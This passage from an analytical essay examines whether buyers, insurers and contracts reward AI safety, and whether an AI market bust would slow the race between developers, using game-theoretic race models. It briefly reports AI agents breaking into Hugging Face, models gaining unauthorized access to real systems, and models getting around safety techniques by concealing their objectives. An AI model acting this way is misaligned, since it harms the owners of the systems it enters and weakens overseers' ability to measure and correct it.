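The developer has a reason to invest even if nobody blames it for accidents, because it can charge more for a safer model. Competition between the agencies adds to that incentive, since each hopes to take business from the others by having fewer accidents. But the developer may still invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the agencies pay a flat fee, and the developer's data is only partly suited to their work (a value of 0.5 in the model). By Tsoy's formulas, the developer then collects a quarter of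 the safety data that would be best for the industry as a whole. The agencies make up the shortfall with their own training, so the final product is just as safe, but each pays to repeat much the same work. The developer's incentive is weaker still if it charges by the token instead of a flat fee.

Tsoy's model supports the claim that businesses will pay to prevent accidents that cost them money. It leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that customers know how safe the product is.

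### Questionnaires, certificates and contracts

Large companies usually check a product's safety before buying it. Their security and legal staff send the supplier a questionnaire about where it stores data, who can read it and how it would handle a breach. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), one group says that eight of its members worked with the company on what a major bank would need. They wanted to settle who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated monitoring can see, and when a person may look. These questions are meant to protect the bank and its clients, and the answers would not show whether the same model could help a stranger attack a hospital.

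Outside audits save buyers from repeating each other's checks. Many software buyers ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines a company's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, an auditor checks whether a company assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses them and keeps records. A company can pass by following its procedures, even if those procedures miss a dangerous fault in its latest model.

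Contracts settle who controls the data and who pays when something goes wrong. Anthropic's terms for American schools, for example, keep student data under the school's control. But software suppliers usually cap the damages they will pay, often at about a year's fees. If a customer pays $2 million a year for an agent that destroys $30 million worth of records, it would bear $28 million of the loss under such a cap. The developer then has more to fear from losing the customer's business than from paying damages under the contract.

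### Insurance

Insurers could reward safety by charging less to companies that use safer AI. For years, most took no account of AI safety. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because nothing in them excluded such losses. Lawyers call this arrangement "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI.

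Insurers worry about many identical claims arriving at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base prices.

In September, most insurers still had no wording on AI, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. By November, AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and those covering professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). For instance, if an employee uses a chatbot to draft a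 warning label and a customer is later injured, a court may have to decide whether the injury arose out of AI.

Insurance exclusions for AI losses may make buyers more careful. Suppose a safer AI agent would cut the yearly chance of a $2 million accident from 5% to 1%. The safer agent would be worth up to $80,000 a year more to a company that must bear the loss itself, but almost nothing extra to one whose insurer would pay without asking about AI. An exclusion therefore gives a company a reason to buy the safer agent, as long as the company knows about the exclusion.

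Specialized insurance could have a similar effect. In 2025 the AI insurance firm Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did at the start. To sell such a policy, an insurer has to measure how well the tool works. Insurers faced the same problem with hacking losses about 20 years ago. They excluded those losses from ordinary policies and then built a large market in separate cyber insurance.

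Insurance probably can't cover the largest harms. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," to cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### The dispute over stored conversations

Customers can also threaten to leave, and in 2026 they did so to oppose one of Anthropic's safeguards. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic began keeping business customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. This overrode earlier agreements to store nothing, known as zero data retention, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic wanted to catch people who split an attack into harmless-looking requests across several sessions or accounts, a pattern that a system cannot detect if it deletes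 each request immediately after checking it.

Many regulated companies found the rule hard to accept. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within days, according to Hale's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (2026). Kanchwala reports in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* that its staff could still use other Claude models that stored nothing. In August, OpenAI introduced a policy that gave customers more control over their data.

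On September 1 Anthropic announced a compromise it had designed with more than 100 customers. Companies could keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems would still look for signs of misuse but send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee would need to read them. The customer's security team then has to deal with the warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

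The new system was not ready, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without storing anything in the meantime. By November 23, customers could keep the records on their own servers, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic therefore gave up some of its ability to detect slow attacks through those customers' accounts for almost 12 weeks. It still checked requests as they arrived, and under *Covered Models*, it may withdraw the exemption if a customer misuses it.

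*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) calls this backing away after pressure from customers. That is fair, though the final design keeps much of the protection. A bank, for example, will want to know if a thief is using its account, and its staff can probably investigate faster than Anthropic's. The design is weaker if the customer is careless or is the wrongdoer, because the warning goes to people who may ignore it.

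Growth and competition explain Anthropic's decision to change the rule better than a shortage of cash does. The company was not short of cash at the time. It was preparing for a stock market listing, and its closest rival had just offered customers what they wanted. To meet customers' demands for the security of their own data, Anthropic had to weaken a safeguard that mainly protects other people.

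### What buyers reward

Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. The respondents' leading measures of success were higher productivity, at 55%, and lower costs, at 51%. These answers do not show that buyers ignore safety. A company may treat security as a condition of buying at all, just as airline passengers compare fares because they assume every airline is safe enough. Futurum is also an analyst firm serving the technology industry. Companies' contracts and records of why they changed suppliers would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish either.

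Anthropic's success with businesses fits the argument, but it also fits several other explanations. Axios attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, which is different from a focus on safety. InterCapital lists coding as the first reason, and reliability and suitability for regulated industries as the second. It cites surveys in which Claude handled 42% to 54% of companies' AI coding work, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. Before the prospectus, the investment data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that existing customers were spending about 40% more than a year earlier, even after subtracting the spending of those who had left. These customers were evidently satisfied, but the estimate doesn't show why.

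Sales after a failure are more informative. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Business customers do not appear to have punished either company. OpenAI told Forlini that the run rate of its business sales doubled between July and September, and Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the same quarter.

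Sales might have grown even faster without the incidents, and customers may have judged that their own systems were not at risk. Still, any loss of sales was too small to stand out. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth that quarter to disappointing models, stronger competition and the data retention rule. OpenAI's flat sales in the autumn followed a model that some programmers disliked. Both cases suggest that businesses respond quickly when a product works badly or complicates their legal duties, but there is little sign that they respond to harm done to someone else.

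### Who bears each harm

How much a buyer will pay to prevent a harm depends on how much of the loss would fall on the buyer.

| Harm | Who loses most | Would the buyer notice? | Buyer's reason to pay for prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | The buyer and its customers | Often, if staff check or customers complain | Strong |
| Data leak | The buyer and the people in the records | Yes, though sometimes months later | Strong, because laws and contracts hold the buyer responsible |
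| Destructive error by an agent | Usually the buyer | Quickly | Strong |
| Misuse by third parties | Victims of fraud, hacking or other attacks | Rarely, unless the attacker used its account | Weak |
| Large-scale loss of control over AI | Potentially everyone | Perhaps too late | Very weak |

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounted fares for bereaved travelers, and ordered the airline to pay compensation. An airline that can be held liable for such errors has a reason to buy a more accurate model, and it can test models by asking them questions about fares.

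Misuse is different because refusing to buy a model does not protect a company from criminals who use it. A bank that lost millions to fraudsters using an AI tool could choose another supplier, but the fraudsters could keep using the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the general problem that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed, hard to trace or borne by outsiders.

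The gap between a safeguard's value to society and its value to a single customer is widest for a catastrophe. If a safeguard would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000, it is worth $100 million to society. A customer that would suffer one ten-thousandth of the damage gains only $10,000 from it. Because that customer would gain just as much if other customers paid for the safeguard, each customer does best by letting the others pay.

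Safety work that businesses pay for may also reduce the larger risks. An agent that asks before deleting files is easier to control, and defenses against prompt injection protect other people as well as the customer. But customers see only what a model does on their tasks, and they can't test what it would do if nobody were checking. Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company also said that its ability to measure how well aligned the models are "may decline as a result". A customer whose agent does good work has little reason to pay for research into that problem.

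### Customers who want fewer limits

Customers sometimes want less of what developers call safety. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on military use was an extreme case, but ordinary companies dislike refusals too. A bank's fraud team needs to ask how scams work, and a model that refuses to answer is useless to it. *Command A* (2025), a report on a model that Cohere built for businesses, treats unnecessary refusals as a fault. Cohere tested the model on requests it should always answer and requests it should always refuse, then averaged the two scores, so a model that refused everything would score 50%, the same as one that answered everything.

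This is a sensible way to measure usefulness, and it lets customers choose stricter or looser settings. But it can push AI firms to weaken safeguards against rare, serious misuse. According to Forrester, Anthropic says Fable 5 hands some questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. A company with 10,000 sessions a day could still have almost 500 with such handoffs. Most of its employees probably mean no harm, so the company would benefit from a looser filter, but the victims of any rare misuse would bear the risk.

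Businesses also want agents to work with less supervision, because checking their work costs money. Suppose an employee paid $60 an hour takes one minute to check each action, which costs $1. If one action in 1,000 goes wrong and costs the company $500, the average loss is 50 cents per action, so the company saves money by dropping the checks. If each mistake also costs outsiders $4,500, the average combined loss is $5 per action, and the checks are well worth their cost overall.

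Anthropic's leaders acknowledge some of this tension. Daniela Amodei said that more capable models had made the pace of deployment a difficult question, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Dario Amodei admitted struggling to balance safety with profits. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, Forrester expects public investors' demands to conflict more sharply with customers' priorities, such as costs and trust.

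### When customers cut their budgets

Customers would pay for less safety in a downturn. In Tsoy's model, a developer and its customers invest less in safety when the market shrinks, because each improvement prevents fewer accidents. If the market halved, *β* were 0.5 and customers did some of their own safety training, total safety data would fall by 37%. Each use of the AI model would then be 26% more likely to cause an accident, although the total number of accidents would fall because people would use it less. Developers and customers would keep their existing data, so the effect would appear mainly in new models and new kinds of work.

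Customers would also gain bargaining power as developers competed for fewer contracts. They could use it to demand better security or a higher cap on damages, but many would probably ask for lower prices. In the model, a developer with less bargaining power invests less in safety, because customers keep more of the benefit.

A customer short of money also faces the pressures that lead firms to put off maintenance and worker safety. It may choose a cheaper model, let an agent work unsupervised or cancel an insurance policy, especially if any accident would probably happen after the next budget. Banks and hospitals are less free to do this because their legal duties to protect clients and patients continue in a recession. A developer that sells mainly to them would keep more of its incentive to invest in accuracy and data security than one that sells to struggling start-ups.

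## Whether a bust would slow the race between AI developers

A downturn would cut developers' budgets as well as their customers'. Anthropic spends about four times as much on computing for research and future models as on serving customers, partly because it fears a rival will build better models first. If a bust made every developer spend less, they might all slow down without agreeing to.

### The case for a slower race

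In the hopeful view, a bust would ease race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster or spend less on safety because rivals might get ahead. Developers would train smaller models. Some would fail or merge, leaving fewer rivals. The expected profit from being first would shrink, so managers would have less reason to hurry. Governments and safety researchers would have more time.

In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, the activist Remmelt (2025) sees a crash as an opportunity to campaign for restrictions on AI. Executives short of money would struggle to resist, journalists would criticize companies they had praised, and the public would be angry about the waste. Remmelt prefers this moment to the aftermath of an AI accident, because an accident bad enough to convince people might mean that AI was already too powerful to restrain. But warnings about powerful AI would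 also sound least believable after a crash, so Remmelt wants a coalition that includes people with other complaints about AI, such as artists and families targeted by deepfakes.

The United States passed the Securities Act after the crash of 1929 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the dot-com crash and the accounting scandals that followed. Both laws mainly protected investors, whom the crashes had hurt. After an AI crash, legislators might likewise regulate lending and accounting before they regulated AI models. California and the European Union passed their main laws on frontier AI during the boom, when politicians were paying attention to the technology. A crash would also shrink the fortunes of donors who hold AI shares and fund much of the research and campaigning on AI safety.

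In a more cautious version of the hopeful view, a bust would cause only a modest delay, perhaps a couple of years if AI share prices halved. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to check whether this is plausible by modeling the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, developers put half of their computing into research, their total computing doubles every six months, and the period lasts 18 months. Halving the research share adds only about four months, because the pace of research depends on the square root of the computing used and the stock of chips keeps growing.

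If the stock of chips stopped growing instead, the period would last about 32 months under Gan's equations. If both happened, it would last about 45 months, a delay of a little over two years. These figures are hypothetical, but they suggest that a bust would slow research mainly by halting data center construction.

### A model of a race

A delay makes AI safer only if developers use the time well, and this depends on how closely they are competing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple model of this problem:

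1. Each of *n* teams has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

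A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*. To win, the runner-up must be less safe than the leader by slightly more than *Δ*, so its chance of success would be just under *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. It therefore has no reason to cut its safety as long as

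*s* ≤ *Δ* / *e*

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, suppose the two best teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and their enmity is 0.5. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader chose 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety level of 0.49, which would give it a 49% chance of success. It would prefer that to letting the leader win, which is worth as much to it as a 40% chance of winning safely itself. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

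### What a bust would change in the model

The table shows the chance of disaster in an imaginary industry, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues and averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Situation | Teams | Spread in capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bust | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Two teams close | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 53% |
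| Winning becomes less valuable | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 45% |
| Differences in capability widen | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Differences in capability narrow | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 83% |
| Teams become more hostile | 5 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| Two teams close and winning becomes less valuable | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 32% |
| Two teams close and the rest become more hostile | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% |

Having fewer teams helps because the leader is then likely to be further ahead. The average gap between the top two is 0.17 with five teams and 0.25 with three. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes the related point that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that ignores safety and wins. If each team had a 20% chance of being reckless, the chance of at least one reckless team would be 67% among five teams and 49% among three.

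Enmity measures how much worse it is to lose the race than to win it, so it includes the value of the prize as well as personal hostility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies it to firms in this way. A bust would lower enmity if it convinced developers that the first powerful AI would earn less than they had hoped, but raise it if they came to believe that only one of them could survive.

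A bust's effect on the spread in capability is also uncertain. A rich technology group might pull ahead of its rivals, which would make the race safer. But if the leader could no longer afford to train larger models, the others might catch up. In the table, enmity among the surviving teams can cancel the benefit of having fewer of them. A narrower spread can do the same, because halving the spread has the same effect on the chance of disaster as doubling enmity.

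A small enough prize could remove the reason to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either observe a moratorium or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, so *W* is the size of the prize. If racing against a paused rival guarantees victory, racing is worth 0.85. If two evenly matched countries both pause, each can expect 1 − *W*/2. Pausing is then better for both if *W* is below 0.3. A bust could lower governments' estimates of the economic prize but might not much change their view of AI's military value.

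### When developers have less money

Teams in Armstrong's model cannot buy capability, so it leaves out the direct effect of money. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. They found that more expensive computing makes a race between identical developers safer only if

*θ* > *α* / *β*

where *α* is how quickly safety improves with the computing spent on it, *β* is the same for performance, and *θ* is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

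Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a developer with a 50% chance of avoiding disaster halves its computing for both purposes. If *θ* is 2, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 59%, because the weaker model is much easier to make safe. If *θ* is 0.5, the chance falls to 46%, because the harm from doing less safety work outweighs the benefit of a weaker model. Nobody knows the real value of *θ*. A bust could also make computing cheaper if data centers lost customers, which would reverse these effects.

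Jensen and colleagues also found that a small advantage for one developer can make a race more dangerous, while a very large one makes it safe because that developer can be careful and still win. A bust that left Google far ahead of everyone else might therefore be safer than one that left it level with a single rival. This assumes that Google would give up some of its lead to improve safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk rises. Giving each firm more money always brings the technology sooner. But in a market with few firms, it can also reduce the risk by letting them pay for safety as well as speed,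 according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. By this reasoning, a bust could reduce the danger if it closed several developers, but increase it if it left a few developers with less money.

### Why impatience could cancel the benefit

Scarce capital also raises the rate at which firms discount future money. In Gan's model, a developer will accept another month's delay only if it reduces the accumulated risk of catastrophe by at least

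threshold = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a one-month head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because a developer gets the full benefit of earning money sooner but counts only its share of the danger its speed creates. A higher threshold means a faster race, at least over the range Gan considers.

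The table shows how a bust could change the threshold. The first two rows come from Gan, and the others apply the same formula. The table gives the prize as a multiple of what each developer would be worth without it.

| Situation | Developers | Prize | Yearly discount rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 3 | 3% | 8.3% |
| One developer closes | 2 | 3 | 3% | 5.0% |
| One closes and capital becomes scarce | 2 | 3 | 30% | 9.5% |
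| The prize also halves | 2 | 1.5 | 30% | 8.2% |
| All three survive but capital becomes scarce | 3 | 3 | 30% | 15.0% |

When capital is cheap, losing one developer slows the race considerably. In Gan's baseline, it would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, though the 75% comes from a pessimistic scenario, not a measurement. But if scarce capital raised the survivors' discount rate above about 22.5% a year, the remaining two would race harder than all three did before. Even if the prize also halved, the race would only slow to about its original pace.

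Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a similar conclusion about patience in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a different model. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time, and the danger grows as the leader moves further ahead of safety research. A lower discount rate makes it easier for the firms to hold back, so a higher rate should make it harder.

The shortage of money that removes competitors also makes the remaining ones impatient, which is probably the most serious theoretical problem for the view that a bust would slow the race. This applies less to Google, which can fund research from its own profits, than to a developer that must keep raising money from investors. But an impatient developer might still be unable to race if it can't afford the chips to train a larger model.

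### Survivors, technology groups and governments

A developer close to failure may risk a hurried launch because other people would bear much of the loss. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found some evidence that people take more risks when they are losing. The experiment paired more than 330 participants in a game where a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. An unsafe move also brought a larger immediate reward, but it increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

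Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe moves more often than those who were ahead. An unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player's next move would be unsafe. But the experiment was designed to test whether the level of risk and players' attitudes to it affected their choices, and neither had a significant effect. The researchers analysed race position afterwards, and its effect was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The setbacks hurt only the players, so the experiment is weak evidence about executives whose decisions could hurt everyone.

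Fear of a reckless rival could keep careful firms racing too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did, but each suspects that the other might never stop. If trust is low enough, both continue until there is a disaster. A nearly bankrupt developer could easily look like a rival that will never stop, so one firm's money problems might make the others less willing to slow down.

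The large technology groups could keep the race going even if every independent developer ran out of money. The leading American groups planned to spend $344 billion on AI in 2025 and about $500 billion in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Engagement-based advertising models are coming for AI*. They could also buy failed developers for their models and staff. Shareholders might force them to cut back, as Meta's did in 2022, but the groups would still be profitable when they decided how much to cut.

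A reader of Remmelt's post raised another objection, that a slump would hurt cloud companies most and leave the surviving developers with cheap computing. The reader reasoned that AI companies can cut training spending quickly, while data centers need years of use to pay for themselves. Remmelt accepted this point and worried that researchers would use the cheap chips to invent more efficient kinds of AI. He also conceded that a crash alone would not stop companies from spreading AI through society. Another reader suggested a feedback loop that favors the hopeful view, in which slower progress puts off investors, developers cut costs, and progress slows further.

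Governments might replace some of the lost investment. OpenAI's leaders write in *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A government that sees AI as vital to its security might fund a struggling developer to avoid falling behind another country. The race would then continue between governments, which can borrow more cheaply than a start-up and may care less about profit.

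A bust could also change what developers compete over. Daniel Barcay of the Center for Humane Technology told Computer Weekly that once growth slows, companies compete for revenue in ways that are "more vicious and more hidden". Developers that could no longer afford to compete on model size might compete harder for users and advertisers. That would reduce the risks from very powerful AI but make flattery and manipulation of users more likely.

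### AI winters and the launch of ChatGPT

Scarce funding has slowed AI research before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had not produced the promised results, and the government withdrew support from most university AI research. American military funding also shrank in the mid-1970s. Researchers call such periods AI winters. Another began in the late 1980s, after the market for specialized AI computers collapsed and companies found that "expert systems", programs built from hand-written rules, were expensive to maintain.

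These winters show that a shortage of money can hold back a field for years, but research continued on small budgets. Between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, researchers developed neural networks that could read handwriting and others that could remember earlier parts of a sequence. Both lines of work became important once data and computing were plentiful. Rivalry between governments helped end the first winter. Japan announced an ambitious computing project in the early 1980s, and the United States and Britain responded with large programs.

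The AI winters are an imperfect precedent, since funders withdrew in large part because the technology had disappointed them. In 2026, by contrast, AI models were improving quickly and generating tens of billions of dollars a year in revenue. A bust could still happen if companies had borrowed too much or built too many data centers, but developers would still have products that people use and pay for. That would give developers more reason to keep competing than researchers had in 1974.

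ChatGPT's launch shows that a technology downturn does not always slow the race between AI developers. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, after the NASDAQ had fallen by more than a quarter since the start of the year. Nvidia's shares lost about half their value that year. Yet ChatGPT's popularity sped up the race. On January 18, 2023, Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts, and five days later it announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine the next day.

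The rivals in this race, Google and Microsoft, were both highly profitable and had plenty of cash. The downturn may have helped AI by encouraging technology companies to move money away from less promising projects. However, investors in 2022 had lost faith in technology shares generally, and ChatGPT gave them a reason to make an exception for AI. They would have no such reason in a bust that began with AI. Although the episode is good evidence that a general slump need not slow the race, it is weak evidence about what would happen if funding for AI itself collapsed.

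### Agreed limits on capability

Developers could also slow down by agreement. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said it would be "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount. In September Amodei called for developers to pace their progress. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace progress.

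On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects it to leave the race largely unchanged. In Gan's model, a developer facing stricter safety requirements still gains as much as before from getting ahead.

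OpenAI went further in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Each developer would promise not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of such limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

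Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve problems. Developers could therefore stay within the limit and keep making their models more capable through later training.

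Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* supports this objection. At a fixed perplexity, models that anyone can download have become more capable about half as fast as the best models overall. If that held for the leading developers, a strict cap would make a year's progress take about two years. The effect could be smaller, because developers would put more effort into the kinds of training the cap did not cover. Even so, halving the speed would be a large gain from a single measure.

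A shortage of cash doesn't explain these proposals well. OpenAI was struggling to raise money in November, and a shared limit could reduce what it needed to spend on training. But Anthropic had called for pacing in September and later delayed its own next model despite its large reserves. Both companies feared what more powerful models might do, and neither wanted to slow down alone. OpenAI also accepted a competitive disadvantage by publishing its perplexity figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the figures would give rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress.

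Tight money could make it easier for developers to agree to limit the training of large models. A developer that cannot afford its next large model gives up little by promising not to train it, and a shared limit would assure its investors that rivals were not pulling ahead. But if a company with plenty of cash, such as Google, expected its competitors to run out of money within a year, it would have little commercial reason to sign an agreement that helped them survive. An agreement among the few remaining firms could also raise objections under competition law, especially if it kept newcomers out.

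Keeping the agreement would probably be harder. A developer that broke it would gain immediately and lose the benefits of a calmer race only later, so a higher discount rate would make cheating more tempting, as it does with shortcuts on quality. Cheap chips could also let companies outside the agreement train models they could not previously afford.

A rule that only some developers follow would reduce the risk much less than one they all follow. In Gan's baseline, if one of three developers almost stops its research, the other two slow down only somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three follow the same rule, it falls to 6%. A bust that forces only the weakest developer to slow down would have a similarly limited effect.

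Outside inspection would help, because a developer can build a lead in secret before it releases a product. Fudenberg and Koh found that the longer this secret period lasts, the harder it is for firms to hold back. In Armstrong's model, however, openness has mixed effects. In the five-team industry before the bust, the chance of disaster is 72% if each team knows only its own capability, 67% if everyone knows everyone's, and 60% if nobody knows even their own. Inspectors might avoid some of the danger if they could check that companies were keeping to a limit without revealing each company's position to its rivals.

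Developers could most easily accept strict limits during a bust, when few could afford to reach them anyway. They would have more opportunity to break the limits once investors returned, so inspections and penalties would need to continue after the bust.
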